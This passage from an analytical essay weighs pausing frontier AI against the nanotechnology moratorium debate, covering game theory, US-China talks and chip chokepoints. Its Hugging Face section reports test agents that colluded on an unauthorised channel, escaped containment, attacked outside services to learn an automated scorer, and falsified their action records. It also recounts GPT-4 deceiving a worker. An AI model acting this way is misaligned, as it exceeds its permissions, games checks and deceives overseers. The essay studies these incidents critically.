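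In a joint statement on 31 March 2023, the four said the letter distracted from what companies were already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic text and images, and the concentration of power in a few firms. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including liability for harm and labels on AI-generated material, but wanted to regulate what companies were doing, starting by making them disclose their training data.

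Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, addressed each of the letter's warnings in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). The signatories feared floods of propaganda, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought people's reliance on AI's inaccurate answers was a more immediate problem. They worried less about machines taking every job than about companies exploiting workers and gaining power over them. They pointed to security flaws in chatbots that companies were connecting to email and other software, rather than to a loss of control over civilisation. They thought regulators should treat AI like other products, with safety and consumer protection rules, instead of trying to contain it like a nuclear weapon.

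The Future of Life Institute replied that it was concerned about both. In answers published the same day as the *Stochastic Parrots* statement, it listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among the harms that AI of any ability could cause. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the letter, argued that a mediocre system in wide use can be dangerous and that people need not choose between near and distant risks.

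This rebuts the charge that the signatories did not care, but the objection to the pause itself remains. A halt on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 on sale with every fault the critics had listed. The letter also called for regulators, auditors and liability rules, which might have helped with those faults but did not require a pause.

On the day of the critics' statement, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. A fault had recently exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The authority also saw no legal basis for how OpenAI had collected training data and no proper check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check and more control over personal data.

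The Italian authority's moratorium was small, and OpenAI could meet its conditions. It supports the critics' view that regulators can act on present harms, since the authority needed only a documented leak and an existing law. The same approach would not have worked against a danger that no law yet covered.

### The attack on Hugging Face

By 2026 companies were using AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with computer tools. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, some of them left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

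Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

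OpenAI first said that the models saw Hugging Face as a source of material for completing the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Wijk and colleagues instead found that the agents already had a way to produce the right answers but expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained improperly, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An unintended fault in the test had made the tasks impossible for many of the agents.

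Investigation showed that the Magic Nano incident was not connected to nanotechnology, but it made the incident with the AI agents more worrying. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others researched ways to alter the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but human investigators rely on the same records.

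The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could redact confidential details, although the investigators said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and there was so much text that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

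Other laboratories had similar cases. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, notes that Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during safety tests in July. Early in August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that recent models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet that appeared deceptive. Meta also disclosed an incident. ABC News singled out OpenAI's case as the only recent one in which a model escaped from a closed test, because the other companies' models already had internet access, by design or by mistake.

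Amodei acknowledged that the Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did minimal economic damage. His alarm came from imagining more capable agents with the same tendencies. People reading the mouse study also had to extrapolate, from injected fibres to fibres in factory air. Toxicologists could at least measure how many fibres workers inhaled, whereas nobody can yet test the agents of 2027.

### OpenAI's two halts

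On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* attributes the pause to the July attack and to tests suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. The company was therefore responding partly to an incident and partly to a measured capability that had not yet hurt anyone.

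The pause was narrow, and smaller training runs and evaluations continued. However, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two weeks. According to Liu, the company had already resumed some of the paused work when it made the announcement, and Altman still expected to release new models soon. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company did not answer questions about when the slowdown started.

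OpenAI used the time to tighten its test environments and improve its monitoring. Liu reports that the new system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and would use about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Liu also quotes sceptics who pointed out that outsiders could not check whether the work was finished, and that a laboratory could use "safety" to explain a training run that was going badly. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Its revenue had grown by 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had reached $12.3 billion and investors were disappointed.

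A second halt followed within weeks. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This halt was broader than the August pause but lasted only 11 days.

The second incident suggests that the August repairs were incomplete. It also shows that a leading laboratory can stop its most advanced work at short notice and start again, which counts against any claim that a brief pause is technically impractical. But OpenAI stopped for reasons specific to its own systems and resumed when it judged them safe enough. The other laboratories did not halt their training, even though the incident was serious.

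### What would anyone have done with the time?

The July attack gives some support to Amodei's view that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she had wrong when she began the investigation, including the number of agents, their motive and their willingness to make sacrifices for one another. If someone who had studied AI risk for years misjudged this behaviour weeks after it happened, researchers in 2023 probably would not have predicted it by studying GPT-4.

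Still, the models of 2023 were of some use for this purpose. When outside testers examined GPT-4 before its release, it told an online worker that it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The testers had helped it, and a single lie is far from a coordinated attack, but this was an early example of a model deceiving someone to finish a task.

Some of the July failures were also in basic containment and monitoring rather than alignment. OpenAI had not kept its agents isolated from one another and did not notice in time when they began communicating. Engineers could have built stricter test environments, alarms and incident-reporting procedures in 2023, and tested them with weak models or human intruders. Amodei's comparison with studying bacteria applies to research on how models behave, but developing better safeguards of this kind doesn't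 require a dangerous model.

A six-month pause would not have guaranteed any of this. Laboratories might have spent the time preparing larger training runs, and they could have improved their security without pausing.

Amodei's dates suggest that waiting for a useful example may leave too little time to learn from it. In September he forecast an internet takeover within 6 to 12 months, or roughly 8 to 14 months after the July attack, the clearest example so far. He thinks researchers could use an extra year or two. By early December, nearly five months after the attack, there was still no binding limit on the pace of development. Cotra expected that within about six months agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She also doubted that the next warning would be as clear, because later agents might hide their actions from people as well as from an automated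 scorer.

These dates are guesses, and the argument is weaker if the real ones are later. If dangerous capabilities are ten years away, researchers will have many incidents to study and the months lost in 2023 will hardly matter.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

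Nanotubes fit the pattern. When the ETC Group wanted to halt new nanomaterials in 2002, there was little evidence of harm. By the time Poland and colleagues had good evidence, the industry was making thousands of tonnes of nanotubes a year. The AI industry has also become more dependent on continued development. Liu reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, so a halt would now cost the company far more than in 2023.

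The dilemma does not show that acting early is always right. If governments had stopped all nanotechnology in 2003, they would have lost useful products to prevent a grey goo disaster that was never close, and they would still have needed the mouse study to learn which nanotubes were dangerous. Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement asked for something similar. They wanted governments to build the means of slowing AI before deciding whether to use them.

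## How strong is the objection that rivals will go on?

A government can stop research only in its own country. If it halts a useful technology and other countries do not, it gives up the benefits and may still face the dangers. Opponents of a halt made this argument about nanotechnology around 2003, and it has been the most common official reason for refusing to slow AI.

### Leadership in nanotechnology

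Before any government had a nanotechnology programme, Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* that a country suppressing research on assemblers would leave the lead to others. In April 2003 the inventor Ray Kurzweil told the science committee of the US House of Representatives that relinquishing whole fields, as Bill Joy wanted, would drive the work underground. He said irresponsible people would carry on, and responsible scientists would lack the tools to defend against them.

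By 2003 several governments were spending similar amounts on nanotechnology. Mihail Roco, who helped lead the American programme from the National Science Foundation, estimated that year's public spending at about $860 million in the United States, $800 million in Japan, $650 million in western Europe and $800 million elsewhere. The total was about $3.1 billion, seven times what governments had spent in 1997. The American share was 28%, so if the United States had stopped alone, nearly three-quarters of the world's public funding would have continued.

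Many members of Congress saw nanotechnology as a race. In May 2003, a few weeks after the ETC Group extended its demand to laboratories, the House passed a nanotechnology bill by 405 votes to 19. President George W. Bush signed the final version, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, on 3 December. It authorised almost $3.7 billion for five federal agencies over four years. Congress listed "ensuring United States global leadership" in nanotechnology among the programme's activities and ordered regular outside reviews of how America compared with other countries. Congress also told officials to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

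Congress never voted on a moratorium, so the talk of leadership shows how unwelcome one would have been, but it doesn't show that fear of rivals defeated one.

The objection was also stronger against a halt on research than against the ETC Group's 2002 demand for a moratorium on commercial production. Scientists in Japan would have kept working through any halt on research. But a government that bans an ingredient in sunscreen can also ban imports that contain it, so foreign firms gain nothing in that market, although domestic firms lose exports. A country that fell behind in making zinc oxide particles would have lost sales, with little effect on its security.

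### A game with two players

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the objection precise. Suppose two rival countries must each decide whether to pause a technology. The table gives the value of each outcome to one country, and the same values apply to the other with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented and only illustrate how each country might rank the outcomes.

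| | The rival pauses | The rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 3 | 0 |
| **Continue** | 4 | 2 |

A country gets 4 by continuing instead of 3 by pausing if its rival pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival continues. Each side therefore continues regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections alone can't solve it, because a country that is certain its rival has paused still does better by continuing.

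If the technology also endangers the country that builds it, perhaps because an AI system could escape its developers' control, continuing alone becomes less attractive. Suppose its value falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other numbers stay the same. A country that is sure its rival will pause then prefers to pause too, because a joint pause is worth 3. It still prefers to continue if it is sure its rival will.

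In between, the choice depends on the probability *p* that the rival will pause:

value of pausing = 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

value of continuing = 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Pausing is better when 3*p* is greater than 2 + 0.5*p*, so *p* must be greater than 2 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. The threshold is this high because a country that pauses loses 2 points if its rival continues and gains only half a point if its rival also pauses.

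John Strand, who owns a computer security company, described the same condition in an interview for *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (Collins, 2026). He said that slowing down only works if each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down too".

This gives a rough measure of what verification is worth. If a country is 60% confident that its rival will pause, pausing is worth 1.8 to it and continuing is worth 2.3, so it continues. If inspections raise its confidence to 95%, pausing is worth 2.85 and continuing about 2.48, so it pauses. When both countries switch to pausing, each gets 3 instead of 2. Each should therefore be willing to accept inspections if their drawbacks, including the exposure of some trade secrets, total less than one point.

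Inspections can also catch cheating early, so that the country that paused can resume before it falls far behind. Pausing alone might then be worth 1 instead of 0, which lowers the confidence that country needs from 80% to 67%. If pausing alone is worth 1.5, a 50% chance is enough. An agreement can therefore work without making cheating impossible, provided that nobody gains a decisive advantage before being caught. Amodei similarly thinks an international agreement must be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic, according to *AI: Between Two Monsters* (Douglas, 2026).

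The biological weapons treaty that Joy took as his model illustrates both points. The 1972 convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but went on secretly building an enormous weapons programme. Western governments learned about the programme in detail only when a scientist defected in 1989. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, but it lost little because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so pausing alone was worth much more than 0.

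The game does not show which set of numbers fits AI. President Trump, whom Collins quotes as saying "whoever wins AI, wins", evidently thinks that continuing alone is worth a great deal. Someone who expects an uncontrolled AI to harm its own makers first would value it much less. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume, and points out that four of the people apparently trapped in the race say AI is a huge and imminent risk. If they mean it, they should be in the second version of the game, where trust is enough, although company heads don't decide what the Chinese government does.

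A greater danger can make pausing less attractive. If a rival's AI could cause a disaster everywhere, a country that pauses alone loses the race and is still exposed to the disaster. The payoff from pausing alone may then fall below 0, so the country needs more confidence that its rival will pause too before it will do so.

### The argument about China

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in April 2023 that he opposed a six-month pause because it would "simply benefit China". In an essay two months later, the investor Marc Andreessen argued against AI safety regulation and called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Both men had money in AI companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which quotes Andreessen's essay, describes technology executives' efforts in Washington to promote the idea of a race. The day after attending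 Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the head of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win the "AI war".

How much a pause would help China depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In late 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models from any country lagged by only about three months.

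These estimates probably understate the American lead. Epoch can compare only models that are available for testing, and American laboratories have stronger unreleased ones. Developers can also train a model to do well on familiar tests without making it equally good at other work. Observers disagree about the size of the lead. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that democracies had a substantial lead in compute but that Chinese laboratories were not far behind in the intelligence of their models. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow down alone, starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model.

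In 2023 the gap was near the top of Epoch's range. Chinese companies took about a year to match GPT-4, so the United States could probably have paused for six months and kept its lead. Schmidt's objection was more reasonable against a longer halt.

Amodei treats China as the toughest dilemma in his plan for pacing. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises his view that companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies had avoided and gain the ability to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

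He had explained in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead can use six months of that lead to make its systems safe and still be in front. A country that is level with its rival has no good options, because it must worry about both how safe the rival's systems are and how much power the rival will gain from them.

The same six months of safety work would leave the United States one month ahead if its lead were seven months, and two months behind if its lead were four. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain is longer than most of these estimates of the lead, so his plan needs either a longer lead or an agreement with China.

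Amodei wants to lengthen America's lead by holding China back. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also asked for action against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Anthropic had lobbied for such controls before it asked for pacing. Chhabra (2025), who leads the company's national security policy, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the Biden administration had not acted fast enough to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI". Senators had heard much the same language about nanotechnology in 2003.

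In early December 2026, Amodei said explicitly that he would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and he warned against the United States delaying by itself (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). A player in the second version of the game would answer this way if he were not yet confident enough in the other side.

Other executives reject even a slight slowdown. Douglas quotes Mark Zuckerberg's warning in August that any policy delaying American model releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. A month is a seventh of the average gap. Delaying a model's release, rather than its training, may also slow foreign rivals, since they can't copy a model they can't access.

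Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he questions what a "lead" means. One country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has more AI in its factories. A lead matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter, and drones require minerals, factories and trained engineers as well as AI. This weakens the claim that a few months' advantage on general tests would decide a war. The argument applies less to cyberattacks, because an attacker needs little besides the model and the computers to run it.

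He also warns that a very large American lead could be dangerous. If Chinese leaders believed American companies were about to gain a permanent advantage, they might attack Taiwan or try to sabotage American AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticises the belief that whoever first builds AI as capable as people will win everything, and the export controls based on that belief.

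### What Beijing answered

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "malicious competition" would disrupt the international governance of AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, accused Amodei of inconsistency for accepting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while asking Washington to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models.

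This is not strictly contradictory, since the United States negotiated limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union while denying it advanced technology. But Xiang has identified a real difficulty for the country that is behind. If both countries pause, they keep their relative positions, which suits the leader better.

Suppose that a joint pause in the game is worth only 1.8 to China because it would preserve the American lead. China would then prefer the 2 it gets when both sides continue, and verification would not change that. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will refuse a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to throttle trade if China will not agree to a mutual deal. In the game, this threat works if it lowers the value to China of continuing below 1.8. But the threat would have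 to be credible, and China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals. The United States could instead make the pause worth more to China, for instance by sharing some of the benefits of AI or letting China catch up part of the way, but it would then give up some of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments began to talk despite the exchange over Amodei's essay. Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington in late September. The summit produced no formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that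 the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI". China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

Neither government promised to slow anything. The incident channel could still affect a later decision about a pause by giving each side evidence of how dangerous the technology is to its own developers. If Chinese officials heard in detail how American agents had attacked Hugging Face, they might see less value in continuing alone. They might also take it as a sign that American agents were becoming formidable, and speed up.

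Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some joint guardrails were needed, but he did not describe any. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), he also said they had discussed superintelligence, though without defining it. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

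The most specific commitment came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in a television interview the next day that the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House had put it in writing.

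Even if Bessent's agreement were put in writing, both countries could obey it while developing more capable models as fast as they liked, because it covers only what armed forces do with AI. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would continue and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met. The two were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

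### Could the leading country slow down alone?

The game assumes that each country's progress is independent of the other's. In practice, Chinese developers learn from American ones, partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, because its developers would have weaker models to distil or steal and worse algorithms to steal. *America First* argues that people who say Chinese progress depends on American models can't easily also say that China would race ahead if American progress stopped.

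If half of China's progress came from copying, for example, a six-month American halt might cut a seven-month lead to four months rather than one.

However, the effect would be weakest at the beginning. A developer seven months behind would still have seven months of American work to copy, and American companies would presumably keep selling their current models. The halt would deprive the developer of new material only as it approached the frontier, when most of the lead would already be gone. Nobody outside the trailing companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying. A Chinese laboratory with enough chips and good researchers could also make its own discoveries, and AI systems that do research would make it less dependent on American ideas.

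Another reply is that a lead has no value unless somebody uses it. If American companies race until their systems are dangerous and never take time to make them safe, a seven-month lead only means that they reach the danger first. This is persuasive, and Amodei accepts it, but the companies have to guess how long the lead is, and they could lose it to a breakthrough or a theft while they are using it. Douglas objects that the plan requires the United States to hold back before it knows whether China will do the same.

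A short pause carries much less of this risk than a long one. If America's true lead over China is at least four months, its companies could stop for two months and remain ahead even if China copied nothing from them. OpenAI has already halted part of its work for shorter periods, and David Sacks thinks the leading companies could slow down without waiting for anyone. The fear of being overtaken is a poor argument against pausing for a few weeks, though it does justify a limit on how long a country pauses alone.

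### Higher stakes, fewer players

The objection to a country stopping alone is stronger for AI than it was for nanotechnology. A government that halted nanomaterials in 2003 risked losing part of an industry. If Amodei is right about drones and cyberattacks, a government that stops AI research for long enough could lose the ability to defend itself. Molecular manufacturing might have had similar military consequences, but no country was close to achieving it, so a country that stopped would not have given up a real lead.

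A joint halt may be easier to arrange for AI than it was for nanotechnology, because fewer countries would have to agree. In 2003 the ETC Group counted more than 30 national nanotechnology programmes. If 30 rivals each decide independently, a government that wants to be 80% sure they will all keep a promise to pause needs to be 99.3% sure of each one (0.993^30 is about 0.8). With a single rival, it needs to be only 80% sure. Nearly all frontier AI models come from American and Chinese companies, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of the activity.

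The comparison exaggerates the advantage somewhat. One country that kept making nanotubes would have done the others little harm, so nobody needed to be 80% sure that all 30 would stop. With frontier AI, a single cheat could matter a great deal. More players could also emerge during a long pause. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, companies in more countries will be able to reach the level at which the United States and China agreed to stop, unless those two can control who gets the chips.

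## Is there a scarce input that could be controlled?

A chokepoint is a scarce input, or a step with few suppliers, that outsiders can use to monitor or stop an activity. Bill Joy feared in 2000 that nanotechnology and advanced AI would have none, because anyone with the right knowledge could pursue them. He was largely right about nanomaterials. Frontier AI has been different so far, because companies train the largest models on chips that very few factories can make.

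### Nanotechnology's ordinary ingredients

No government could have rationed the materials and equipment used to make carbon nanomaterials without disrupting much of chemistry. In 1990 Wolfgang Krätschmer, Donald Huffman and their colleagues made the first visible quantities of fullerenes by evaporating graphite rods in helium, with equipment that many physics departments already owned. In 2004 Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, by peeling graphite with adhesive tape. Chemists can make carbon nanotubes with a furnace, a gas such as methane and a little metal as a catalyst.

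Restricting electron microscopes would probably have been a poor way to control nanotechnology, even though only a handful of companies made the best ones. Steelmakers, hospitals and chip factories used the same instruments, and a laboratory can make nanoparticles without being able to see them.

Researchers also needed very little material. At the 2008 mouse study's dose of 50 micrograms, one gram of nanotubes would have been enough for 20,000 mice. Enforcing the ETC Group's broadest demand would have meant searching thousands of university and company laboratories for quantities that fit in a test tube.

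Governments did have one good control point, the sale of finished products. A sunscreen company has to put its name on the bottle and send it to shops, where a regulator can find it. That is how German shops could remove Magic Nano so quickly. Controlling sales suited the ETC Group's 2002 demand about commercial production and the later campaign against nanoparticles in cosmetics, but it could not halt laboratory research, which produces nothing for sale.

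### From lithography machine to power supply

Companies train frontier models on chips called AI accelerators, and several firms contribute to each one. A lithography machine projects circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest patterns. A fabrication plant uses these machines to turn wafers into processors. Another plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. The memory supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The company that designed the accelerator sells it to a data centre owner, who needs a large, steady supply of electricity to run it.

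Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for most of these steps as of July 2026, mainly from 2025 data. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives high-bandwidth memory shares for the second quarter of 2026; these add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, a Dutch company | 100% | Akimitsu |
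| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | Plants in Taiwan, mostly TSMC's | 92% | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% | Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | Akimitsu |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | About 86% | Akimitsu |
| Cloud data centres | The three largest cloud companies | 63% | Akimitsu |
| Electricity | Many generators and utilities | No dominant supplier | Akimitsu |

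Akimitsu measures concentration by squaring each supplier's percentage share of the market and adding the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. EUV lithography scores 10,000 and advanced packaging 8,100, but cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of frontier models about 1,150. A regulator who intervenes earlier in the supply chain therefore has fewer firms to deal with.

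Some steps in chipmaking also serve many other industries. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor output. A cap on packaging or high-bandwidth memory would therefore affect almost only AI, while a cap on advanced fabrication would also affect phones and laptops. A shortage of this memory is already holding the industry back. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

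Controls at different steps would take effect at different speeds. Lithography machines are few enough to track individually, since ASML sold only 86 new ones of all types in the second quarter (ASML, 2026). But if ASML stopped selling them, factories would keep making chips with the machines they have. ASML could slow them sooner by refusing to service those machines. Servicing and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion that quarter. Even then, companies could train models on the chips they already own, whereas cutting the electricity to a data centre would stop a training run at once.

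Electricity limits growth, since a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu. It is otherwise a poor chokepoint, because so many companies generate it.

No country controls the whole supply chain. The United States depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, while China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips require. China began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. A country that uses its position in the supply chain to force a pause on others should expect them to retaliate in the same way.

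### How many chips a large run needs

Nvidia's H100 accelerator, which went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run might use 40% of that, because the chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip performs

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law takes effect, therefore needs

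10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At roughly $30,000 each when new, the chips would have cost nearly a billion dollars. Later chips are faster, so researchers often count them in "H100-equivalents".

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a figure of about 10 megawatts for a data centre with 10,000 H100s, so the 32,000 in the training run would draw about 32 megawatts. A furnace for growing nanotubes draws a few kilowatts. If a nanomaterials laboratory, with its ventilation and microscopes, draws 100 kilowatts, the training run uses as much power as 320 such laboratories. It also draws that power day and night in one place, and has to get rid of the heat.

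These numbers are large for a laboratory but small for the AI industry. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, so the run would need about one in every 630. A developer could also perform the same 10²⁶ operations with fewer chips by running about 8,000 H100s, drawing 8 megawatts, for a full year.

### Designs for a pause button

Al Ramiah and colleagues also designed a system for enforcing their compute limit, the "Compute Pause Button", which has technical, traceability and regulatory parts.

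The technical part consists of limits built into the chips. Under offline licensing, a chip needs a valid licence to keep working, and regulators could impose a pause by declining to renew licences. Another mechanism restricts which chips can be linked, so an owner could not secretly combine several small clusters into one big enough for a frontier training run.

Traceability means knowing where the chips are. Regulators would keep a global register, record each change of owner, and require sellers to check their customers' identities, as banks do. The regulatory part covers legal powers, including export controls, limits on chip production, and penalties.

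Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax. Legislators set the rates, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. Similarly, governments would set a compute limit, licensed chips would block most forbidden runs in advance, and inspectors would compare records of sales and use. The parts depend on one another, since a licensing rule has no effect on a chip that lacks the necessary hardware, and a register does not stop a registered owner from breaking the rules. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some mechanisms are not ready, especially those that require hardware changes.

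Koopmanschap, who also worked on that design, and Barten later compared eight proposals of this kind and asked at what cluster size each measure would stop working. They divide enforcement into stopping violations at known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones.

They think the first two are technically feasible. At a known site, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they were still unsure, they could shut the site down. So few factories make new chips that inspectors could follow each chip from production to installation. A secret factory is not yet a realistic worry, because frontier chips are too complex to make and require too large a plant.

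Finding hidden chips is harder. Satellites can usually spot a cluster of 10,000 H100s because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. The evidence for the 10-megawatt detection limit is weak, however, because it comes from one image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

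The 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations, at 32 megawatts, is well above that limit, while the year-long version is just below it. Sales records help with smaller sites. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think on the order of a million would remain untraced after a fuller search. A million H100s could perform about 31 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. Someone would still have to house and power them without attracting attention, which is difficult but not impossible for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

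Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what would happen after an inspector found a violation.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a simpler method that needs no new hardware. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier laboratories. They could question employees, visit data centres and read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. They could therefore check restrictions that nobody can verify by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision.

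The drawback is that inspectors would learn their rivals' trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that both governments can already steal most of these through hacking, bribery or coercion. This is only partly reassuring, because theft takes time and can fail, and Dario Amodei wants to make it harder.

AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases for more than two decades and counted nuclear warheads by hand. That is good evidence that hostile governments can accept intrusive inspections. But counting warheads was easier than tracking trained models would be, because a warhead is a physical object that somebody has to move, whereas an employee can copy a model and send it as a file.

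### The June 2026 withdrawal

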